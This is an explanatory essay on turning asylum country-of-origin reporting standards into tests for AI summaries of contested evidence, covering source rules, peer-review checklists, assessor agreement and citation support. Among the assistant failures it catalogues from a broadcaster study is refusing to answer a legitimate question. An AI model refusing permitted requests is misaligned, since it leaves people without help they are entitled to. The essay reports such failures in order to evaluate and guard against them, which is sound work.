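# Country-of-origin reporting standards as tests for AI summaries of contested evidence

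## What country-of-origin reports are and the rules they follow

Asylum authorities use country of origin information (COI) to assess claims for protection. It covers a country's politics, law, human rights, armed conflicts, economy and humanitarian conditions at a given time. If an applicant says that a militia drafts teenage boys in a certain province, the official assessing the claim cannot go there to check, so the official reads a COI report. In it, a researcher has gathered what governments, journalists, aid agencies, academics and witnesses have reported, with a reference for each statement.

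Researchers who write country-of-origin reports follow published rules on sourcing, balance, corroboration and traceability, so that a reader who distrusts the author can check the work. Language models now write summaries from the same kind of disputed material, and these rules could serve as a specification for those summaries.

A COI report seldom proves an applicant's story. According to the International Protection Appeals Tribunal's *Guidance Note on Country Information* (2024), which governs asylum appeals in Ireland, COI more often helps a tribunal judge whether an account is plausible and fits other evidence, and it cannot by itself predict what a particular person may suffer. COI can still decide a case when the authorities doubt the applicant's credibility, as Dawson (2013) pointed out in *Discussion Draft on COI Due Process Standards and Explanatory Notes*, a paper for a working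 party of refugee-law judges. The worst result of a bad report is refoulement, the return of a person to a country where they face persecution. Gyulai (2011) argues in *Country Information in Asylum Procedures*, a study for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, that the field needs firm rules because of this danger.

### Who writes the reports and who reads them

The main author at European level is the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), which was called the European Asylum Support Office (EASO) until January 2022. Its *Country of Origin Information (COI) Report Methodology* (2023) sets out its working rules. The agency publishes overviews of a whole country and reports on one or several topics. It may draft them in house, share the drafting with national researchers, adopt a report that a member country offers, or hire an outside provider.

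Most asylum authorities also have their own COI unit. The working group behind ACCORD's *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026), a document from a project on artificial intelligence in COI, includes eleven units, among them Cedoca in Belgium, Landinfo in Norway, Staatendokumentation in Austria and the Country Policy and Information Team of the UK Home Office. ACCORD, which is part of the Austrian Red Cross, writes reports, trains researchers and manages ecoi.net, a public database that covers more than 160 sources. It has also drafted at least one report jointly with the EUAA, according to the agency's *Methodology* (2026) note to that report. Non-governmental organisations write reports too. Immigration New Zealand lists the Asylum Research Centre, which takes requests for reports on individual cases for a fee.

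Country-of-origin information (COI) research was hardly a profession thirty years ago. In Gyulai's account, researchers consulted the few human-rights reports that existed on paper, which were often a year or more old. From the late 1990s the internet gave them access to thousands of reports and news items, and their main difficulty became choosing among these rather than finding any information at all.

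The EUAA writes for case workers, researchers and policy-makers in national authorities, for courts and tribunals, and for EU institutions. ACCORD also lists applicants' legal advisers as users. Officials use COI before they interview an applicant and again when they check the testimony and assess the risk of return. Both sides of an appeal therefore read the same report, and either may have a motive to attack it.

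### Why the evidence is disputed and hard to check

The people best placed to know what happened often have a stake in how it is reported. Governments deny abuses, armed groups claim victories, and human-rights organisations campaign. Researchers often cannot visit the place themselves. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this problem in *Sufi and Elmi v. the United Kingdom* (2011), a case about returns to Somalia, in paragraphs that Dawson reproduces. The judges accepted that investigators cannot always work near a conflict and may have to rely on informants with first-hand knowledge. But they thought it "virtually impossible" to assess the informants' reliability when the informants are anonymous and the report gives no information about their operations in the area. In that situation, the judges would check whether the informants' conclusions agreed with the other available information,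 which helps only if that information does not come from the same informants.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every report is true. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* (2026), a guide to the UK ministry's country reports, notes that sources favour newsworthy events and that human-rights organisations concentrate on abuses, so the pattern of reported incidents may not show how likely an incident is. Five arrests at a protest suggest a much higher risk of arrest if ten people attended than if 500,000 did. The point is sound, though the ministry making it also defends asylum refusals in court. Reports can also understate abuses where people cannot report them. For Afghanistan, ACCORD turned to interviews with experts, according to the notice *ACCORD report on Taliban information practices, women and girls in Afghanistan* (2025).

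A long list of footnotes can also hide a report's dependence on a few sources. The EUAA's July 2026 report on security in Syria covers all fourteen governorates. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026), a Syrian monitoring group, notes that the report relies heavily on one database of conflict events, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project, for its security incidents. In an Arabic statement, the group counted 382 citations of its own work in the same report. It has an obvious interest in advertising that number, but the count suggests how much a report can depend on one organisation's methods.

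### Where the rules come from

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, made the first major attempt to write the standards down in February 2004. According to Gyulai, its paper dealt mostly with cooperation between states, and ACCORD and its partners produced the first full system that September in a training manual. They updated the manual as ACCORD's *Researching Country of Origin Information* (2006). They tied each standard to a stage of the work: relevance to framing questions, reliability and balance to choosing sources, accuracy and currency to searching, and transparency to writing up the findings. They also added four procedural principles: equal access to the information for both parties, use of public material, impartial research, and protection of the applicant's personal data. ACCORD revised the manual in 2013 and again in 2024. The latest edition, quoted in the notice *New Edition of COI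 Training Manual* (2024), describes the core standards of 2004 as "now widely recognised and accepted".

Refugee-law judges wrote their checklist as recipients of reports. *Judicial Criteria for Assessing Country of Origin Information*, issued by the International Association of Refugee and Migration Judges in 2006, contains nine questions about the relevance and age of the information, its sources and method, and its impartiality and balance. The last question, which is absent from the researchers' lists, is whether courts in other countries have already scrutinised the material.

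The asylum authorities of eight European countries agreed on the Common EU Guidelines for processing COI in April 2008. These contained the seven criteria that the EUAA uses today, in nearly the same words. EASO published its first methodology in June 2012, set up a working group of specialists from seven countries in 2017 to revise it, and issued the revision in June 2019. The February 2023 edition has the agency's new name and an updated description of its mandate, but its methodology is identical to the 2019 version.

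No newer edition appears to have replaced the 2023 methodology. The EUAA's *Quality control* (2026), a note to a report finalised on 9 June 2026, still names it. The Home Office's June 2026 guide cites it as a standard, along with the 2008 guidelines and the 2024 manual. In substance, the EU rules in force are more than three years older than ChatGPT and were written for human researchers.

When Gyulai compared the systems of UNHCR, ACCORD, the judges and the EU authorities, he found no significant differences in content, which he called unusual for such a controversial field. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court cited a version of the standards in a 2008 judgment, and the Irish tribunal adopted all seven EU criteria. This agreement is a good reason to try the standards as a specification, because both authorities that refuse claims and organisations that support claimants endorse them.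 It is weaker evidence that the two groups would apply them in the same way, because nobody objects to a rule that sources should be trustworthy.

### The seven standards

EUAA researchers assess every source, and the information it provides, against seven standards:

- Relevance: a close connection to the fact, event or matter in question.
- Reliability: trustworthiness with regard to that fact, event or matter.
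- Objectivity: a basis in fact, free from the influence of emotion, speculation, prejudice, interests or bias.
- Accuracy: precision, absence of distortion, and conformity with factual reality.
- Currency: information that fits the time in question and is up to date or the most recent available. The glossary adds that the events must not have changed since its release.
- Traceability: the extent to which a reader can identify the primary source of a statement (the one with first-hand knowledge) or its original source (the one that first documented the matter).
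- Transparency: clear, intelligible and unequivocal information. In the glossary the term also includes openness about how the researchers obtained, assessed and presented it.

The EUAA's list leaves out balance, although the EUAA defines it in its glossary and asks for it throughout. To be balanced, researchers should give all relevant considerations proportionate weight. ACCORD pairs balance with reliability, and the Home Office lists balance in place of the EUAA's objectivity.

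A reader can judge traceability from the report and its references, but judging accuracy as the EUAA defines it would require knowing the facts themselves, and a reader who knew those would not need the report. Under the Irish tribunal's version, researchers can achieve accuracy by cross-checking and corroborating, which means comparing sources with one another. This is a reasonable substitute for knowing the facts, but sources can agree and still be wrong.

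The EUAA declines to rank the seven criteria because their importance depends on the topic. It also allows researchers to use information that fails some of them. For example, a report may include a partisan account if it meets other criteria and the drafter points out the bias. The 2008 guidelines, which Dawson quotes, were a little stricter. They put relevance first, required drafters to leave out irrelevant material, and left only the other six criteria unranked.

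When a standard is not met, these rules usually require the drafter to tell the reader, so anyone grading a summary has to look for that warning. A grader cannot simply average seven marks, or reject a summary because one of its sources is biased. The EUAA does bar deliberate fabrications meant to mislead and harm. Otherwise, drafters have a good deal of discretion, and two competent researchers could write different reports from the same material without either breaking a rule.

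### Why the reports stop short of law and policy

A COI report may state that civilian deaths in a province rose for four years in a row, but not that an applicant from the province faces a real risk of serious harm. "Real risk" is a legal threshold that a decision-maker has to apply to one person's circumstances. The EUAA therefore excludes legal assessments, policy and guidance on decisions from its reports, including from the drafters' own conclusions. Its reports also carry a standard disclaimer that words such as "refugee" and "risk" are not used in their legal sense.

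According to ACCORD, research has to proceed independently of its later use because someone who already knows which decision or argument the evidence must support will tend to find evidence for it. EU law also divides the work. The EUAA coordinates a "common analysis" and guidance notes on particular countries, which are separate from its country-of-origin reports. Member states must take the analysis and guidance notes into account, but they keep the authority to decide each application.

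The UK Home Office's Country Policy and Information Notes combine COI with an "assessment" of whether a particular group is generally at risk. The same team drafts both. A note may record many violations serious enough to count as persecution but still conclude, based on their frequency, scale or circumstances, that the group is not generally at risk. The assessment links to the relevant COI, which lets readers check this reasoning. The drawback is that the people who select the evidence work for the ministry that will have to defend the conclusion.

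People rarely separate facts from verdicts when they ask a language model a question. Someone who asks whether a city is safe wants both in one answer, but a summary that followed the COI rules would give the facts and leave the verdict to the reader.

### From terms of reference to peer review

The EUAA divides report production into preparation, research, drafting, quality control and publication. Before production starts, it chooses a country based on the number of applications, decision rates, and what national COI specialists and EU institutions say they need. It then sets the terms of reference, a list of the topics and questions the report has to address, such as how an insurgent group recruits its fighters. The terms appear in an annex, and the drafter has to use the introduction to explain any departure from them, so readers can check the report against the questions it was meant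 to answer.

Preparation means dividing up the tasks and setting deadlines. During research, the drafter breaks each topic into smaller questions, looks for sources, and assesses both the sources and their information against the seven standards. Where publications leave a gap, the drafter may interview people by telephone or on a fact-finding mission. The agency asks for a detailed record of all sources so that it can defend the report if challenged. The drafter then writes the report, arranging the material by theme, bringing agreeing and conflicting statements together, and giving at least one reference for every piece of information.

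COI researchers from national units and the EUAA then review the draft using a checklist. They comment, check sources and suggest additions, but they do not approve the text. The drafter decides what to change and must respond to every comment they reject. UNHCR or other outside experts sometimes review the draft too. Specialists from Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden reviewed the report of 9 June 2026, and the drafters added information until 29 May. The EUAA's *Quality control* note to a report of November 2025 makes clear that review does not amount to endorsement and that the agency alone is responsible for the result.

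The set-up determines how much of this work a model summary replaces. A model given a fixed set of documents does the drafting and the part of the research that involves weighing one statement against another. A model with a search tool also chooses the sources. Kanoulas (2025), in *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence's Potential in COI Research*, a paper for UNHCR, sees a role for models in cross-checking facts, extracting names and dates, filling in report templates, flagging biased language and translating. The user's question replaces the terms of reference, so readers have little to check the summary's coverage against. Nobody telephones a witness, and no researcher from another country checks the footnotes unless someone arranges it.

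ACCORD expects summaries of supplied documents to be easier to control than answers from a model that does its own searching, because a checker can compare the output with the input. But a model that searches may find information that would otherwise be missed. For any tool, ACCORD wants reliable and accurate output, with all information traceable to its sources. It also wants compliance with the research methods in its 2024 manual and with ethical guidelines that the project had not yet developed, and as much human verification as the risk requires. ACCORD does not specify how much reliability or oversight is enough, and expects developers to decide that separately for each tool.

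### Terms from machine learning

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from the words before it, so it can produce a fluent statement with no basis in any document. This error is called a hallucination. Lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, does not eliminate hallucinations. ACCORD explains that a low temperature makes the output more consistent, so the model may make the same mistake every time.

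Retrieval-augmented generation is a common countermeasure against hallucinations. *Enhancing Country of Origin Information Research with AI* (Hallmann, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an architecture that combines a language model with the retrieval of external information. In a typical version, software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and supplies them to the model as the basis for its answer. Kanoulas suggests linking a model to ecoi.net and expects this to reduce hallucinations to a minimum, whereas ACCORD speaks of partial mitigation. ACCORD's caution seems right, because the search can miss a relevant passage and the model can make claims that the supplied passages don't support. A grounding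 check, which tests whether the supplied documents support every claim in the answer, can detect unsupported claims but not missed passages.

Many such checks depend on entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must accept the second. "Police arrested forty protesters in the capital on 3 May" entails that police made arrests in the capital in May. It does not entail that police routinely arrest protesters, even if that seems likely. Software can classify whether a passage entails a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. It compares only the two texts, so a statement that accurately repeats a false report will pass.

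A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The evaluator gives the judge a source passage, a sentence from the summary and an instruction, such as to decide whether the passage supports the sentence. The judge returns a verdict, often with a reason. This makes it practical to check thousands of sentences. But judges make mistakes, so their scores mean little until someone has compared a sample of their verdicts with those of careful human readers.

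## How a professional rule becomes a testable requirement

The case for using the country-of-origin standards as a specification for model summaries depends on four premises:

1. A reader who cannot check the sources needs what the rules protect.
2. An evaluator can write each rule as a check with stated inputs and a pass condition.
3. Competent assessors who apply the check to the same summary reach the same verdict.
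4. A summary that passes still serves the purpose of the rule.

There would be little reason to borrow rules from asylum work if readers could easily check everything themselves. Unless someone can turn the rules into checks, they remain good advice for writers, but assessors cannot use them to decide whether a summary is acceptable. If assessors disagree, the result depends on who did the grading. A model might also pass every check and still mislead its reader, which can only be found out through a trial on a whole summary.

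### Do readers need the protection?

Asylum applicants are badly placed to check a COI report because, according to *Towards the Ethical Publication of Country of Origin Information*, they and their legal advisers usually have less access to COI than the authorities do. The rules partly make up for this. The EUAA generally wants drafters to use named sources that anyone can consult, and it publishes its reports so that everyone has equal access to the information.

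Somebody reading a chatbot's answer at home seems to need less help, because the answer often comes with links and most questions don't matter enough to justify the trouble of checking. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rest may have no need to check, or they may be taking the answer on trust. The foreword to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, which makes the second explanation more likely.

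Opening the links does not always let a reader check the claims. When Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a Radio France programme but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. It took another claim from a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde.

The objection still holds for trivial or undisputed questions. Someone asking how many countries hosted the 2026 World Cup does not need an account of source reliability. People need one when they will act on disputed facts and cannot check them, because they lack access to the documents, cannot read the language or have no time. Some of these people work in asylum, where ACCORD reports that COI researchers, decision-makers and legal advisers already search with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.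 So the premise is sound for a narrower group than all chatbot users, and the rules are a specification for summaries written for that group.

### Writing the check

Some rules are easy to turn into tests. The EUAA requires a reference for every piece of information, so a summary passes if each factual statement has one. An assessor can check this from the summary alone, without knowing anything about the country. The evaluator still has to settle points that the EUAA could leave to common sense, such as whether one footnote at the end of a four-sentence paragraph covers all four sentences. The evaluator must also decide whether a footnote is needed for the statement that London is the capital of the UK, which the EUAA considers too obvious to need corroboration.

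Words such as "trustworthy", "objective" and "proportionate" are harder to convert into tests. *Paper on Ethical considerations for the use of Artificial Intelligence in COI*, ACCORD's notice of a paper it wrote for UNHCR, describes COI as qualitative, descriptive and dependent on context. If that is right, an evaluator has to choose between two flawed kinds of check. A check that counts something, such as the number of sources, will reward a summary for having many of them. A check that asks "Is the summary balanced?" only restates the rule as a question.

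But the EUAA often writes its rules as conditions, which are easier to test than the bare standards. For example, it treats a source as dubious if researchers cannot assess it as reliable, either because the source is opaque about matters such as its agenda and its presence in the field, or because it selects or distorts information to advance its agenda. The drafter may still use a dubious source if the information is relevant enough, but must state why the source could not be considered reliable. An evaluator can turn this rule into a check that uses the summary, its sources, and a list of the dubious ones. The summary passes if it gives a warning, with the reason, wherever it relies on a source from the list.

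Someone still has to draw up the list, and people may disagree about what belongs on it. But this judgement is now separate from the grading, so an evaluator can publish the list before any model writes a summary and let others dispute it. The entries should be specific. In one of the EUAA's examples, an insurgent group truthfully reports that armed clashes took place but exaggerates the government's casualties and minimises its own. The list should name the group's casualty figures, because naming only the group would require a warning even where its reports are dependable.

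This approach works for much of the methodology because many of the EUAA's rules are about disclosure. It works less well for balance, where the evaluator has to add a condition that the EUAA never wrote. So although an evaluator can write a check for each rule, some checks will include the evaluator's own decisions as well as the profession's rules.

### What the assessor needs to have

Some checks require only the summary. Others also require the sources, a record of the search, or knowledge of what actually happened. These requirements affect what a check costs and what a pass can prove.

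The EUAA gives its peer reviewers a checklist of 22 questions. The table sorts them by the minimum an assessor would need to answer each one.

| What the assessor needs | Subjects of the questions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone, including the question or terms of reference it answers | Structure; readability; relevance; coverage of the terms of reference; absence of recommendations or policy guidance; neutral, clear and precise language; variety of sources; references for quotes, for all information and for fact-finding missions; a complete bibliography; an introduction for little-known sources; enough footnotes to justify words such as "several" | 15 |
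| The summary and its sources | Reliability of the sources; whether the drafter assessed that reliability properly; warnings about dubious sources; agreement between the text and the cited source; use of primary sources | 5 |
| The search record | Significant gaps in the research | 1 |
| The facts of the world | Whether the information is current | 1 |

A few of these placements are debatable. A bibliography shows the variety of sources that a drafter used, but not the ones the drafter found and ignored. An assessor who opens a cited newspaper article may find that it repeats a human-rights report, but the EUAA asks for primary sources only "when possible", so the assessor may have to search again to find out whether the original was available. Dates alone do not show whether information is current, because a two-year-old description of a prison system may still be right, while a description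 of a government may be out of date the day after a coup.

Fifteen of the 22 questions require only the report itself. These are the easiest to check and automate, but a fluent language model is also most likely to pass them, since it can easily produce tidy structure, neutral wording and a complete-looking bibliography. If an evaluator simply counted the questions passed, a summary that misreported every source could still score 15.

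The EUAA tells reviewers to verify accuracy, but the checklist has no question about whether the report's statements are true. The closest question is whether the text reflects what the cited source says. In one case from the BBC/EBU research, CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This matched the 2023 CBC story it cited, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and NATO had 32 members. An assessor who checked the answer only against that story would have missed the error.

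The search record is the input that evaluators are most likely to lack. The EUAA's researchers keep one, though its peer reviewers can also find gaps from their own knowledge of a country, and must name a specific source for any information they want added. For a model that searches the web, the equivalent record would be its queries, the results it received and the pages it opened. Developers may have to keep such a record. ACCORD notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, although in February 2026 it could not tell whether tools for COI research would count as high-risk. Evaluators can mostly avoid the problem by giving the model a fixed set of documents.

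### Five footnotes a page

Three of the checklist questions are only about whether the reviewer randomly checked footnotes. One check is for whether sources were properly assessed, one for whether the text agrees with its sources, and one for whether primary sources were used. The EUAA gives a number only for the primary-source check, about five footnotes a page.

A reviewer who checked five footnotes and found all five faulty could truthfully tick the box on the EUAA's checklist. This does little harm there, because the EUAA calls the checklist a reminder and has reviewers write their findings as comments on the draft. But anyone who turns the checklist into a test has to decide how many faulty footnotes are too many.

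If one of a page's ten footnotes is faulty, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss it half the time. The method is much better at estimating how common such faults are across a long report. If a share *p* of footnotes is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen footnotes are all sound is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At five per page, a reviewer of a 60-page report would check about 300 footnotes. If all are sound, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the report's footnotes are faulty.

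Copying the EUAA's number would give a much weaker test than the one its reviewers carry out, because a model's summary may be only a page long. Five sound footnotes from a single page would not rule out, at the same level of confidence, that the tool gets 45% of its footnotes wrong. An evaluator should therefore check every footnote in a short summary, or sample footnotes from many summaries written by the same tool.

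### Who already asks AI tools to meet the standards

COI organisations have started to make these demands themselves. ACCORD and Staatendokumentation, the Austrian asylum office's COI unit, run a joint project called ACUTE to write standards and guidelines for AI in COI research. They also plan to produce a handbook, offer training, and select or build a prototype if they find it useful and feasible. The project's first publication, ACCORD's February 2026 assessment, includes general requirements for AI tools.

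Some of what ACCORD asks for is already specific enough to test. A tool that adds machine-translated sources to its search results should label them and let users exclude them. It should do the same for social media, which only some COI units use. Users should also be able to tell which steps AI carried out alone and what inaccuracies this may cause. An assessor could check these points in an afternoon by using the tool.

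ACCORD does not set thresholds for reliability and accuracy, leaving them to be set for each tool according to its function, use and risk. This is reasonable because an error in a suggested search term wastes a few minutes, whereas an error in a summary may end up in a refusal letter. But developers could look at their tool's results first and then choose a threshold that it meets, so they should set and publish the threshold before testing. ACCORD mentions a "minimum standard of specification" for every tool but does not say what this would contain.

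A rule's meaning can also depend on how a standard defines its terms. ACCORD defines transparency as the ability to trace all information back to its sources, which the EUAA calls traceability. The EUAA's standard of transparency is broader and also covers how sources were chosen. A tool could therefore meet ACCORD's requirement with good footnotes alone, without explaining how it chose its sources.

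Kanoulas, writing for UNHCR in February 2025, keeps the broader meaning. He presents the seven standards as requirements for COI research and expects users to be able to understand the whole research process, including how researchers selected sources and drew conclusions. He also adds an easily tested condition that researchers may use outdated information only if it is relevant to the report's purpose and the report explicitly puts it in context.

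Kanoulas expects language models to do some of the checking as well. They could compare statements across documents and flag discrepancies, look for old publication dates and detect emotional language. These checks are useful, but they need only the text or its sources, so a model could do them perfectly and still miss a false statement that every source repeats. Models can also introduce errors. Kanoulas gives the example of a model that fills in the "Recent Events" section of a report template with an invented peace treaty.

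ACCORD's paper for UNHCR considers how far generative models are compatible with the COI standards and where they may conflict. It argues that AI must not undermine the existing standards, and it recommends changes to protect them.

ACCORD already uses AI in its work. Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala (2026) interviewed the organisation for a London School of Economics student project, *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*. They report that ACCORD produces short English and German summaries for ecoi.net with a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned (given extra training) for the task. Staff check the summaries for style, errors and hallucinations, and have found and corrected invented details. As of December 2025, ACCORD had no department-wide framework for its use of AI. Without agreed checks, it is hard to know how many errors staff miss.

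### A precedent from broadcasting

Public broadcasters have turned professional standards into a test for AI answers. For the BBC/EBU study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 of the answers, plus 353 answers to extra questions that some broadcasters had added.

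The journalists graded each answer for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation (adding words that imply a viewpoint the source did not express) and context. They could find no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answer "don't know". The EBU defined these grades by how the issues would affect the reader. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. This is a good way to write a pass condition because the grade reflects the purpose of the rule, but the journalist has to predict what would mislead someone else.

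In the main set, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

The broadcasters chose common audience questions that most of them had published something on, not difficult ones, and they lifted any technical blocks that kept the assistants from their articles. However, they began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have affected the choice of sources. They also have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They hid the assistants' names from the graders, which protects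 against favouritism towards one company but not against a general dislike of AI answers.

Sourcing aside, the assistants did worst on changing or disputed matters. Journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40% of those to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", but in only 9% of answers about the number of World Cup hosts. The 45% average may therefore understate how often these assistants mishandled contested evidence.

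This study is a poor guide to current products. It tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running 2.5 Flash, and the models have improved a great deal since. The BBC had already seen the share of answers with significant issues fall from 51% in its own first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. No later round appears to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a news item from July, still gives the October 2025 figures. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a separate benchmark of AI chatbots by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation.

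The study's more lasting product is its list of the ways answers go wrong. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and EBU published alongside the results, contains 38 types of failure. Fourteen are about sourcing, eight about accuracy, four about direct quotes, three about context, two about separating opinion from fact and one about editorialisation. The other six are "operational" failures, such as an over-confident tone or refusing to answer a legitimate question.

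These failures also differ in what an assessor needs to detect them. The answer alone shows whether sources are missing, and it may also show an error of logic. For example, Perplexity's answer to the Georgian broadcaster GPB stated that 1tv.ge had no information about Musk making a Nazi salute, then concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not made one.

Assessors can find other failures only by opening the source. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Gemini wrote that the US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but its White House source described them as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Another type of failure on the list is a false claim that a source was unavailable. To catch this, an assessor would need to know what the assistant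 searched for or repeat the search.

A list of faults is easier to grade against than a list of virtues. "Does the quotation match the source word for word?" leaves less room for argument than "Is the report accurate?" But an answer can avoid every listed fault and still have one that nobody thought of, and the BBC and EBU say that their list is not exhaustive. It has no entry for false corroboration, in which several sources appear to agree but all took the information from the same place. The closest entry covers wrongly crediting secondary or syndicated material. COI researchers have a specific rule against false corroboration, so their standards would add to the broadcasters' list.

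### Do assessors agree?

At the EUAA, reviewers and drafters can disagree because the drafter decides which comments to accept. Disagreement is harder to accommodate in a pass-or-fail test, where two competent assessors may differ on whether a summary is adequate or misleading.

The BBC/EBU results show how much can depend on whether a journalist judges an issue to be significant. While 45% of answers had a significant issue, 81% had an issue of some sort. For ChatGPT's sourcing, journalists found significant issues in 160 of 678 answers and lesser issues in another 234. Its failure rate is 24% if only significant issues count and 58% if all of them do. A strict journalist and a lenient one could notice the same faults and still report very different results. The journalists answered "don't know" for only 15 of those 678 answers, but people can be sure of their judgements and still disagree.

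To keep the grading consistent, the organisers briefed the journalists and gave them definitions and examples of each grade. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked whether the evidence supported every significant issue and whether the journalist had classified it correctly. They also compared similar cases, and the central team made a further check. Because these checks concentrated on issues already reported, they were better suited to removing false alarms than to finding faults journalists had missed.

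The method appendix does not describe any stage at which two journalists independently graded the same answer. Each broadcaster also generated its own answers. If Finnish journalists reported more problems than Spanish ones, the Finnish answers might have been worse or the Finnish journalists stricter, and readers could not tell which from the grades alone.

To find out whether a check is dependable, an evaluator has to give the same summaries to at least two assessors who work separately. The share of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading, because it can be high even when they rarely agree on which summaries fail. Suppose two assessors each pass 90 of 100 summaries. If they both pass the same 83 and both fail the same 3, they agree on 86. But of the 17 summaries that at least one assessor failed, both failed only 3.

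Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each assessor passed and failed summaries at random, at their usual rates. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reporting only the 86% would hide how little the assessors agreed about which summaries were bad.

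One of the two main ways to improve agreement between assessors is to ask narrower questions. Assessors will seldom disagree about whether a sentence has a footnote, and a fixed list of dubious sources leaves them less to dispute when they check for warnings. It is harder to judge whether a passage supports a sentence, and evaluators have studied agreement on that question separately.

The other is to combine the judgements of several assessors. If one assessor's scores have reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* assessors' scores as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With a reliability of 0.4 for one assessor, the average of three reaches 0.67 and the average of five reaches 0.77. The formula holds only if the assessors' errors are independent. Five people who share a mistaken idea of what "neutral" means will agree and all be wrong, as will five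 runs of the same model judge.

Evaluators should therefore establish separately for each check that assessors agree, since this premise is the least secure of the three. They can reasonably expect agreement on whether references are present and whether quotations are exact. For neutrality, reliability and balance, they should measure agreement before they publish a pass rate. If trained assessors still disagree after the evaluator has narrowed the question, the rule should not decide whether a summary passes. An assessor can still raise the problem as a comment, as the EUAA's reviewers do, and the person responsible for the summary can answer it.

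## Traceability: whether each statement is supported by its citation

The EUAA requires at least one reference for every piece of information, preferably to the primary or original source. Drafters give it in a footnote on the same page and in full in the bibliography, so a reader who doubts a statement can look up where it came from. A model's citation can meet or fail this purpose in four ways:

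- It exists: the cited document is real and the reader can find it.
- It supports the statement: a reader who opens the document finds the claim there. This is citation support.
- The model used it: the model relied on the document when it wrote the statement. This is citation faithfulness.
- It leads to the origin: the document is the primary or original source, or as close to it as a reader can get.

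A citation can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose a summary states that a militia drafted boys in a certain province in March and cites a newspaper article that does report the drafting. The model may still have generated the claim from its training data and added the article afterwards because it matched. The newspaper may also have relied on an aid agency that the summary doesn't mention. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, warns that a displayed list of sources often establishes only whether the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't establish even that.

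Researchers have done the most work on citation support.

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a sentence *s* as supported, or "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), if the system supplies part of a source, *P*, and a typical listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". The evaluator chooses how confident the listener must be.

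The definition also specifies when the sentence is read, because "the ceasefire began two years ago" can be true one year and false the next. Sentences that depend on their context need rewriting before anyone can check them. For example, "They also recruit in religious schools" becomes "The insurgents also recruit in religious schools". Annotators who cannot tell who "they" are mark the sentence as uninterpretable and do not check it against the source. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source during this step because people who can see it tend to fill in what the writer left out.

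The annotators then opened the source and decided whether it supported all of the output. They had to fail an output that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail. Five people judged each output. Their agreement on this question, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance), was between 0.69 and 0.79 on four sets of data. Agreement between the annotators and two experts on a small sample was lower, between 0.54 and 0.61. The annotators were more lenient. For example, they accepted an answer about a charity that the singer John Mayer had founded, but the experts rejected it because the matching sentence in the source named the founder only as "mayer", which left some doubt about whether he was the same man. In a COI report, where several commanders may share a name, a checker who was this lenient could accept a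 statement that blames the wrong man for an atrocity.

Human writers did worse on this test than two summarisation models. In a sample of 200 news articles, annotators judged 54% of journalists' highlights to be fully supported by the article, compared with 87% of summaries from a model that wrote in its own words and 99% from one that copied sentences from the article. These percentages leave out summaries that the annotators could not interpret. The annotators judged each summary as a whole, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail it. Even so, the ranking shows that copying is the safest way to pass, whereas the EUAA tells its drafters to organise information by theme instead of quoting one source after another.

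### Citation recall and precision

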